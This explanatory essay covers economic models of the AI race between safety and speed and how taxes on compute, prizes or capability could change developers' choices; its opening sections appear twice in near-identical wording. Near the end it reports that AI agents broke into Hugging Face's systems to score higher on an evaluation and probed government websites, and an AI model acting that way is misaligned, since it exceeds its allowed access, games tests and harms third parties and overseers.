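# Taxes in models of the AI race between safety and speed

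## What is the race, and where could a tax enter it?

A race model of AI development is an economic model of developers who gain by finishing first and lose some speed when they take precautions. Researchers use these models to study why a developer might skimp on safety even though a disaster would hurt that developer too. Legislators have begun to draft taxes on the computing power, electricity and data centres that AI developers buy, and on the AI output they sell. Few published race models include a tax, so researchers need to adapt them somewhat before using them to work out what a tax would do.

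### Two developers and one budget

Suppose two developers are building frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Each buys compute (chips and the electricity and buildings to run them) and splits it between capability compute, which makes its system stronger, and safety compute, which makes the system less likely to cause harm. The safety–speed tradeoff, in its simplest form, is that a chip used for one can't be used for the other at the same time.

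Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put this into equations. Write C for a developer's capability compute and S for its safety compute. The capability it reaches is p = B·C^β, and its chance of winning is its share of the total, q₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂), so a developer with twice its rival's capability wins two times in three. Its safety is s = A·S^α·p^(−θ), where s stands for the odds that it causes no disaster: s = 9 means nine to one, or 90 per cent. A, B, α and β are constants that describe how well compute turns into safety and capability. When θ is positive, a stronger system needs more safety compute to stay equally safe. In the authors' base case either developer can cause the disaster, and the chance σ that neither does is the product of their two separate chances. Developer 1's payoff is then

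u₁ = σq₁ − (1 − σ)d − r(C₁ + S₁)

where d is what a disaster costs the developer and r is the price of a unit of compute.

The prize, here worth 1, is what the winner gains and the loser does not. Rivalry is how much a developer dislikes another's safe success compared with its own; Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in an early model of such races, call it enmity. This payoff also reflects rivalry. Losing a safe race is as bad as a catastrophe when d = 0, and a third of the way from catastrophe to victory when d = 0.5. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Jensen and colleagues find theirs by computer because the equations have no simple solution.

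In some models, disaster either happens or does not. Others spread the danger over time, so the useful quantity is the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, converts hazards to a probability by adding them up to a total H, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

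### A harm that the developer does not pay for

Suppose the two developers are level, each has a 95 per cent chance of causing no disaster, and d = 0.5. Leave out the compute bill, which will not change. Each expects a payoff of about 0.403. Now developer 1 moves some compute from safety to capability. Its chance of causing no disaster drops to 90 per cent and its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent. (The probabilities are illustrative, and the payoffs are a calculation from the formula of Jensen and colleagues, not a result of theirs.)

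Developer 1's payoff rises to 0.441, so it has reason to switch. Its rival's payoff falls by 0.133 to 0.270, and the chance of disaster rises from 9.75 to 14.5 per cent. About 0.090 of the rival's loss comes from a chance at the prize passing to developer 1. The other 0.043 comes from the extra danger, and developer 1 doesn't bear that loss. It also doesn't bear the losses of everybody outside the race, which neither developer's payoff includes.

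Economists call such a cost an externality. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, define it as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect. The idea of taxing it goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920. If the tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, whoever decides on the activity will treat that harm as a cost. In the example, a charge of 0.043 on the switch would more than cancel developer 1's gain of 0.038. A charge that also included the public's losses would be larger, possibly much larger.

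Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk from frontier development as an externality, because the gains are private while society and future generations bear the risk. They also concede that its probability and expected harm are "inherently speculative", which is a serious problem for a tax whose rate should equal that harm. In practice, taxing the switch would also require an inspector who can see how a developer divides its compute, so most taxes fall on something related that is easier to measure.

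### Five places for a tax

Jensen and colleagues study changes in the price of compute, including subsidies, and have no separate term for a tax. Adding one at each place where a government could plausibly charge gives an extended payoff, which is not theirs:

u₁ = (1 − w)σq₁ − (1 − σ)d − (r + t)(C₁ + S₁) − mC₁ − F − ap₁

| Where the tax enters | Symbol | What it changes at the margin |
|---|---|---|
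| The price of all compute (a uniform compute tax) | t | The next unit of compute costs more, by the same amount for capability and for safety. |
| The price of capability compute alone | m | The next unit of capability compute costs more; safety compute costs what it did before. |
| A fixed licence fee | F | Nothing, for a developer that stays in the race; only the decision to stay costs more. |
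| The size of the prize | w | A better chance of winning is worth less. |
| The capability reached (a capability tax) | a | The next step up in capability costs more, whatever produced it. |

Suppose compute costs 0.02 a unit and the government adds a tax of 0.01. Moving one unit from safety to capability still costs nothing under the uniform tax, but it costs 0.01 under the charge on capability compute. The uniform tax could change the split, because a developer that can afford less compute may want to divide it differently. Any such effect has to come through the size of the budget, since the uniform tax doesn't change the relative price of the two uses.

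The capability tax and the charge on capability compute look alike in this model because capability comes only from compute. Outside the model, a developer that finds a better training method can get a stronger system from the same chips, which raises its capability tax but not its compute charge.

Technical writers use "safety tax" and "alignment tax" for something that is not a government tax. The full title of the paper by Jensen and colleagues includes "safety tax", which they take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They use it to mean the extra cost of deploying a system that shares human values rather than an equivalent one that does not. "Safety penalty" is a better name, and θ governs its size in the equations above. The penalty can even be negative. Few people will buy a self-driving car that is fast but unsafe, so in that market precaution and performance may go together.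 Either the safety penalty or a real tax can be large when the other is zero.

### What a tax office could measure

Faivre and Cen's survey, from July 2026, is the fullest account of which instruments a government could administer. Tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, are easy to count at the point of sale, but a tax on them would miss training, which is how developers make more capable models. A tax on purchased data-centre compute would cover both training and use, but a large firm could avoid it by building its own data centres. A per-unit charge on all data-centre use, including a firm's use of its own, would prevent this.

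Electricity and water are easier to tax because utilities already meter them. An excise (a tax on one specific good or activity) on a data centre's electricity would cover all the computing done there, whoever owns the chips. But metering does not distinguish AI from other computing, and the bill would go to the building's operator, who might not pass it on to the developer. In the extended payoff, the compute and electricity taxes both enter as t, and neither separates safety compute from capability compute.

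Faivre and Cen consider taxing only systems above a threshold of training compute or model size, but call such thresholds brittle because firms can restructure to stay just under them. They also consider tax relief for systems that do well on public safety tests, but warn that a firm may learn to pass the tests while changing little about the risk. For the dangers of very large models, including catastrophe, they suggest taxes on unusually high profits, though they acknowledge that these taxes don't price any particular harm at the margin. This makes the tax for the harm at the centre of the race models one of the least targeted instruments in the survey. I think that reflects how hard the harm is to measure more than a fault in the survey.

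## What is the race, and where could a tax enter it?

A race model of AI development is an economic model of developers who benefit from finishing first but slow down when they take precautions. Researchers use these models to study why a developer might skimp on safety even though a disaster would hurt that developer too. Legislators have begun to draft taxes on the computing power, electricity and data centres that AI developers buy, and on the AI output they sell. Few published race models include a tax, so using them to judge one takes some adapting.

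### Two developers and one budget

Suppose two developers are building frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Each buys compute (chips, and the electricity and buildings to run them) and splits it between capability compute, which makes its system stronger, and safety compute, which makes the system less likely to cause harm. The safety–speed tradeoff, in its simplest form, is that a chip used for one can't be used for the other at the same time.

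Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put this into equations. Write C for a developer's capability compute and S for its safety compute. The capability it reaches is p = B·C^β, and its chance of winning is its share of the total, q₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂), so a developer with twice its rival's capability wins two times in three. Its safety is s = A·S^α·p^(−θ), where s stands for the odds that it causes no disaster: s = 9 means nine to one, or 90 per cent. A, B, α and β are constants that describe how well compute turns into safety and capability. When θ is positive, a stronger system needs more safety compute to stay equally safe. In the authors' base case either developer can cause the disaster, and the chance σ that neither does is the product of their two separate chances. Developer 1's payoff is then

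u₁ = σq₁ − (1 − σ)d − r(C₁ + S₁)

where d is what a disaster costs the developer and r is the price of a unit of compute.

The prize, which the winner gains and the loser does not, is worth 1 here. This payoff also includes rivalry, which is how much a developer dislikes another's safe success compared with its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this enmity in an early model of such races. With d = 0, losing a safe race is exactly as bad as a catastrophe, while with d = 0.5, losing lies a third of the way from catastrophe to victory. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither developer gains by changing its own alone. Jensen and colleagues find theirs by computer because the equations have no simple solution.

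Their disaster either happens or does not. Other models spread the danger over time. The useful quantity is then the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds the hazards up to a total H and converts it to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of one per cent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

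### A harm that the developer does not pay for

Suppose the two developers are level, each has a 95 per cent chance of causing no disaster, and d = 0.5. Leave out the compute bill, which will not change. Each expects a payoff of about 0.403. Now developer 1 moves some compute from safety to capability. Its chance of causing no disaster drops to 90 per cent and its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent. (The probabilities are illustrative, and the payoffs are a calculation from the formula of Jensen and colleagues, not a result of theirs.)

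Developer 1's payoff rises to 0.441, so it has reason to make the switch. Its rival's payoff falls to 0.270, and the chance of disaster rises from 9.75 to 14.5 per cent. Of the 0.133 that the rival loses, about 0.090 reflects a chance at the prize that passes to developer 1, and the other 0.043 comes from the extra danger. Developer 1 does not bear that 0.043, or the danger to everybody outside the race, whose losses appear in neither developer's payoff.

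Economists call such a cost an externality. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, define it as an uncompensated cost that falls on third parties and that market prices do not reflect. The idea of taxing externalities goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920. The tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, so whoever decides on the activity counts that harm as a cost. In the example, a charge of 0.043 on the switch would more than cancel developer 1's gain of 0.038. A charge that also included the public's losses would be larger, possibly much larger.

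Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk from frontier development as an externality, because the gains are private while the danger falls on society and future generations. They also concede that the risk's probability and expected harm are "inherently speculative", which is a serious problem for a tax whose rate should equal that harm. A tax on moving compute from safety to speed also has a more practical problem, which is that an inspector would have to see how a developer divides its compute. Most proposed taxes instead fall on something related that is easier to measure.

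### Five places for a tax

Jensen and colleagues study changes in the price of compute, including subsidies, and have no separate term for a tax. Adding one at each of five places where a government could charge gives an extended payoff, which is not theirs:

u₁ = (1 − w)σq₁ − (1 − σ)d − (r + t)(C₁ + S₁) − mC₁ − F − ap₁

| Where the tax enters | Symbol | What it changes at the margin |
|---|---|---|
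| The price of all compute (a uniform compute tax) | t | The next unit of compute costs more, by the same amount for capability and for safety. |
| The price of capability compute alone | m | The next unit of capability compute costs more; safety compute costs what it did before. |
| A fixed licence fee | F | Nothing, for a developer that stays in the race; only the decision to stay costs more. |
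| The size of the prize | w | A better chance of winning is worth less. |
| The capability reached (a capability tax) | a | The next step up in capability costs more, whatever produced it. |

Suppose compute costs 0.02 a unit and the government adds 0.01. Under the uniform tax, moving one unit from safety to capability costs nothing, as before the tax. Under the charge on capability compute, the same move costs 0.01. The uniform tax doesn't change the relative price of the two uses, but it may still change the split, because a developer that buys less compute may want to divide it differently.

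The capability tax and the charge on capability compute look alike in this model because capability comes only from compute. Outside the model, a developer that finds a better training method gets a stronger system from the same chips, so it owes more under the capability tax but not under the compute charge.

Technical writers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values rather than an equivalent one that is not. Jensen and colleagues, who use "safety tax" in the full title of their paper, take the term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. No government collects this tax, so "safety penalty" is the better name. In the equations above, θ governs its size. The penalty can even be negative. Few people will buy a self-driving car that performs well but is unsafe, so in that market precaution and performance may go together.

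### What a tax office could measure

Faivre and Cen's survey, from July 2026, reviews taxes that a government could actually run. A tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, is easy to count at the point of sale, but it misses the training of new models, which is how the frontier advances. A tax on purchased data-centre compute covers both training and use, but a large firm can avoid it by building its own data centres. Charging per unit for all data-centre use, including a firm's own, would close that gap.

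Electricity and water are easier to tax because utilities already meter them. An excise (a tax on one specific good or activity) on a data centre's electricity would cover all computing on the chips, whoever owns them. But metering doesn't distinguish AI from other computing, and the bill goes to the building's operator, who may or may not pass it on to the developer. The compute and electricity taxes both enter the extended payoff as t, and neither distinguishes compute used for safety from compute used for capability.

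Faivre and Cen consider taxing only AI systems above a threshold of training compute or model size, but they call such thresholds brittle because firms can restructure to stay just under them. They also consider tax relief for systems that do well on public safety tests, but warn that a firm may learn to pass the test while changing little about the risk. For the dangers of very large models, including catastrophe, they suggest taxes on unusually high profits, though they admit that these do not price any particular harm at the margin. The harm at the centre of the race models is therefore matched with one of the least targeted taxes in the survey, which probably reflects how hard that harm is to measure.

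### What legislators have proposed

The closest proposals to using a tax to slow AI come from commentators, not from bills. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reports in *課徵算力稅 美國主流議題* that John Arnold, a Texas billionaire and philanthropist, said shifting taxes from labour to compute was the only way to limit AI's excessive development. In the same article, the economist Anton Korinek says that a compute tax could both raise revenue and curb the activity, and Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT, supports one as a way to slow automation. They are worried about jobs. Pascual Restrepo of Yale objects that the tax would raise the cost of drug discovery and weather forecasting and might push the industry abroad.

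The taxes proposed in Congress are mostly meant to raise money for workers and communities. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens and spend the proceeds on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise on data centres' energy use so that, in her words, "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock (Reason, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, 2026), which would fall on the prize for winning the race.

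Senator Ron Wyden's plan has more political weight, because he is due to chair the Senate committee that writes tax law. A white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) describes a "low single-digit" tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators, meaning their revenue before any costs. For an operator with a 10 per cent profit margin, a 3 per cent tax on receipts would take 30 per cent of profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* estimates that the total tax burden could exceed 100 per cent of profits in some places. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) also describes a 10 per cent version from Senator Ruben Gallego and a bill from Senator Bernie Moreno that would tax away any state or local incentives. The law firm thinks none of these is likely to pass on its own, though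 Congress could include one in a larger bill.

States have gone further. Virginia lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Mountain Media News' *Senate budget proposal keeps data center sales tax exemption* describes an earlier plan from the state's Senate to charge $35 to $45 per kilowatt of backup generator capacity, based on the capacity permitted rather than the power produced. Once a site had its permit, the charge would have stayed the same however much its chips were used, so it would have acted more like a fixed fee than a compute tax. In Wyoming, a committee voted 13–1 on 30 November for a bill to tax data centres of an acre or more at the rate for factories. One legislator asked whether companies would keep each building just under an acre, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance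 Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026).

Many states still give the industry favourable tax treatment. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* puts the cost of Ohio's sales-tax exemption for data centres at $1.6 billion in 2026, compared with a forecast of $136 million, and the governor has paused new applications. Ending such an exemption raises the price of compute, as a new tax would. In November, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American firms that build data centres abroad (WOKV, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*), but he wants to bring the data centres to the United States rather than reduce their number.

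The danger of the race is not the stated reason for any of these measures. They are all American, so they do not show what other governments have considered. In the opening list of aims a tax could serve in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) includes discouraging "speculative investment", which is about the closest the list comes to addressing the danger of the race.

The main federal response to the danger itself contains no tax. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and leaves speed alone, and in his model it does not slow the race. Audits could still raise safety effort. When Gan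 raises every lab's safety share of compute from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs also move from 50 to 75 per cent research, at their customers' expense, and the catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. (The 75 per cent is a scenario input, not an estimate.)

A tax might do things that the accord does not. Suppose that without a tax the leader would finish in month 18 and its rival in month 21. A tax might delay both by six months, to months 24 and 27, without changing the precautions they take. It might delay the rival more, so that they finish in months 24 and 30, doubling the leader's margin from three months to six. Or it might lead them to put more of their effort into precautions, so that whoever wins is less likely to cause a disaster. A single tax could also do some of each.

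## Why do racing developers choose too little safety?

In the two-developer example, developer 1 cut its safety because it gained more from better odds of winning than it lost from the extra danger. How far a developer will cut depends on how close its rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works this out in a model small enough to solve by hand. The model has no tax, but it shows clearly what limits a leader's precautions.

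### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. (In Jensen and colleagues' equations, s stood for odds, but here it is a probability.) The losers' precautions make no difference, since only the winner's AI gets built.

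A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e measures rivalry and is unrelated to the e in 1 − e^(−H). A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would put e above 1, but Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out. The payoffs in the earlier example, with d = 0.5, correspond to e = 2/3.

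Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. This is the leader's margin in capability units, where one unit is what a team gains in score by dropping every precaution. The leader picks a safety level s, and the second team has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can undercut the leader by lowering its own safety to just below s − D, which wins the race and is worth almost s − D. Undercutting pays when

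s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > D/e.

A leader that wants to keep its place can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e. If D is at least e, it can choose total safety. A third team is further behind and would have to cut more safety to win, so it doesn't limit the leader any further. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same D/e, though they explain the second team's reasoning in words, without algebra.

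If D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the highest safety the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. At that level the second team gets 0.2 whether it accepts defeat or undercuts, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team would get 0.25 by accepting defeat and almost 0.3 by undercutting. It would therefore undercut, and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.4 to about 0.15.

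A leader with no rival would choose total safety. Both teams would be better off if the leader could also do so in the race. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the second team could then win with safety of just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets by losing, and it has no way to promise that it won't. So the teams end up with less safety than they themselves want, even without counting the harm to people outside the race.

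D/e is also the most safety the leader can choose in equilibrium, but the leader may choose less. Suppose the second team has already cut its safety to 0.1. The leader must then cut its own to 0.3 to stay in front (if it wins ties), and those two choices are also an equilibrium. The same reasoning gives an equilibrium for any leader's safety between 0.2 and 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss these worse equilibria, which follow from their payoffs. They pick the safest equilibrium, which both teams also prefer.

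A tax is easy to add to this model, in which the prize is worth e. Suppose the government takes 20 per cent of the prize. With e = 0.5, a successful winner now gets 0.9 instead of 1, while a team that loses to a safe rival still gets 0.5. This makes undercutting less attractive, and the highest level of safety the leader can maintain rises from 0.40 to 0.45. (This is an extension of the published model, not one of its results.) The improvement is small, but the tax doesn't require an inspector to measure anyone's precautions.

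### Teams, rivalry and the reward for skill

To find the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. When µ = 1, dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability, and when µ = 4 it can make up for only a quarter of that gap.

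With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is µ/(n + 1). If µ is no larger than e, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), which is one minus the average of D/e. A longer formula covers larger values of µ, where some leaders are far enough ahead to be totally safe. The percentages below come from these two formulas.

| | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
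|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, µ = 1 | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Chance of disaster, µ = 4 | 12% | 23% | 27% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two teams are usually closer in skill when there are five teams than when there are two. Less rivalry makes the race safer, and so does a larger µ, which measures how much skill affects who wins. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody takes any precautions.

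As an exception to the result on the number of teams, adding teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take large risks, since strong ones expect to win anyway, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. For e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent, but for µ = 1 the same change raises it from 56 to 72 per cent. The effects of rivalry and µ have no such exception. In this model, the race is safest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have since added market structure to one-shot races of this kind.

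Armstrong and colleagues think governments and funders can do little about µ, beyond steering research towards methods where skimping on safety gains a team little. They are more hopeful about reducing rivalry, which teams could do by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Merging also reduces the number of teams.

Not every race model makes developers too reckless. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who copy whichever behaviour has paid best. Unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but risk a setback that costs them everything they have earned. In a short race with a large prize, if unsafe work is 50 per cent faster, the outcome depends on the chance of that setback:

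- Above 78 per cent, developers learn to be safe without any regulation.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all earn more if everybody were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.
- Below 33 per cent, they earn more on average when everybody is unsafe, and forcing them to be safe lowers that average.

In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the final prize, and safe behaviour can win at levels of risk where it would lose in a short one. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, and in the main version of their model the setback falls only on the developer who took the risk. They report similar results when the other racers share the damage. A disaster that also harmed the public would make recklessness harder to justify, so the 33 per cent threshold shouldn't be applied to catastrophic risk. Only the middle range resembles the race in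 Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### When does a developer stop scaling?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it. A real developer can check its rival and its own results every month and decide whether to continue. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that decision for two firms whose only precaution is to stop. Each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm stops, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm immediately sees when the other stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

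While either firm is still scaling, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. During that time, the risk depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both firms stop scaling, they keep earning profits and face no further risk.

A firm that scales for a little longer raises all its future profits by some proportion, but risks losing them all in the meantime. It should continue as long as the proportional gain exceeds the hazard, which is the chance of that loss over the same period. If another month of scaling would raise profits by 5 per cent, the firm continues when the hazard is 3 per cent a month and stops when it has climbed to 6 per cent. The size of the profits doesn't affect the decision, because the gain and the possible loss are both proportional to it.

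The gain also depends on where the rival is, so Fudenberg and Koh can't give a single stopping point for every case. They prove an upper and a lower bound on how far the frontier goes:

- **The upper bound** is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed that the rival was about to freeze. This belief is too optimistic, because while both are racing the rival keeps advancing and takes back some of the profit. Neither firm goes beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too.
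- **The lower bound** is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got started. In the model, a more advanced rival never lowers the proportional gain from scaling. The last firm still active therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

One of the paper's examples shows how wide the range can be, using arbitrary time units and numbers that are not estimates. The prize the firms divide grows at a rate of 0.3 with a firm's own technology. A firm that is level with its rival gains another 0.5 from taking a larger share, for a total of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so at time t it is 0.2·e^(0.4t). The upper bound is the time when this hazard reaches 0.8, which is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47.

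The two firms would do better with an enforceable agreement. If they advance together, each keeps half of the prize throughout, so neither gains the 0.5 in share that it hopes for. Their joint gain is only 0.3, and the hazard reaches that level at time 1.01. Adding up the hazard to each stopping time gives the chance of disaster by then. The figures below are calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and parameters.

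| Stopping point | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| What both firms would choose under a binding agreement | 1.01 | 22% |
| Lower bound without an agreement | 1.91 | 44% |
| Upper bound without an agreement | 3.47 | 78% |

In every equilibrium, the firms take the frontier past the point they would choose jointly. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, the two firms stop together at the upper bound. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the outcome is too dangerous even by the firms' own standards.

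The stopping rule also implies that a profit tax won't make firms stop sooner if its rate is the same at every level of capability. A 20 per cent tax, for example, would cut profits by a fifth, but another month of scaling would still raise them by the same proportion, so the firms would stop exactly where they would have without the tax. To make them stop sooner, a tax has to take a growing share as capability rises. If such a tax cut the proportional gain from 0.8 to 0.7, the upper bound would fall from 3.47 to 3.13 and the chance of disaster by then from 78 to 71 per cent. Both tax cases are extensions of the model. The tax on the winner's prize worked in the model of Armstrong and colleagues because it narrowed the difference between winning and losing, whereas taxing both firms' profits at the same rate doesn't change their relative positions.

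The results depend a good deal on the assumption that the danger ends when scaling ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that stays at its peak after both firms have stopped. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases in the hazard, so the decision to stop depends on how fast the hazard is growing relative to the sum of the hazard and the firm's discount rate. In the example, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, so two tied firms with a gain of 0.8 would never meet the condition for stopping. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level prolongs this kind of race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to protect.

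### What the heads of the companies say they want

Public statements by developers fit these models fairly well. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied, "I would prefer that." On another panel, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said, "I think so." Both exchanges are in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Fudenberg and Koh combine the two exchanges in their introduction, which makes it look as if Amodei had endorsed a pause. He agreed only to a slower pace and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

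Transformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each side therefore gets more by racing, both when its rival races (2 rather than 0) and when its rival doesn't (4 rather than 3).

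Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a prisoner's dilemma only while the hazard is low. Once it is high enough, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. This coordination problem is easier to solve, because a firm that trusts its rival to stop has no reason to keep racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a tax has to be large enough to make racing unattractive even against a rival that has slowed down. In a coordination problem, good evidence that the rival is slowing down might be enough to make a firm stop without a tax.

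The Davos remarks don't show which of the two describes the companies. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everybody, and would cheat only if the pause weren't enforced. Executives also have reasons to sound careful in public, and while nobody else is stopping, they can say they would stop if everybody else did without having to do so.

A written policy is somewhat better evidence, because a company can be held to it. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the D/e result, since a developer with a larger margin can be more cautious. It doesn't confirm the formula, because D/e rises smoothly with the margin, whereas a pledge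 of this kind takes effect at some threshold. The revision also shows how easily a company can change such a policy when the race tightens.

### Why would a developer pause alone?

The companies' actions later in 2026 are harder to explain. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the pause covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development. Anthropic said in a post at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest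 models after its agents probed government websites.

None of these pauses waited for a binding agreement, though in a prisoner's dilemma no developer would pause without one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can't pause because it chooses its level of safety only once. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop before its rival does but can't start again, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant their pauses to be temporary.

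The simplest explanation is that the companies learned something about the hazard. If the hazard in the numerical example turned out to be twice as high at every point, the upper bound would fall from 3.47 to 1.73, and a firm that had already reached 2 would want to stop at once. A breach by a company's own agents could change its estimate by that much. Another explanation is that a company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. It might pause to repair its controls even if it thought the risk of catastrophe was zero. Those consequences would be closer to the personal setback in Han and colleagues' model than to a disaster that ends the whole industry.

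A second model by the same economists does allow pauses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than the firms' top speed. The hazard begins only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety research has reached. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

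Whether firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real, changing one. Take one of their examples, in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Two cutoffs then follow from their main theorem:

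- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and two level firms can't sustain pacing.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit when both firms race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the growth that one firm gives up when it slows down alone. Between the cutoffs, the decision can be very close. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, a difference of about 1.5 per cent. A small tax on racing could change the leader's decision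 here, though the values are this close because of the parameters they chose.

The pauses of 2026 could belong to the top range, where a developer slows down whatever its rival does, or to the middle range, if each company expected the others to show similar restraint. The pauses lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to tell which range they belong to. They are also weak evidence of what a developer would do if caution threatened its lead, because a company three months ahead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead. At most, the pauses show that developers sometimes give up time for safety without being forced to.

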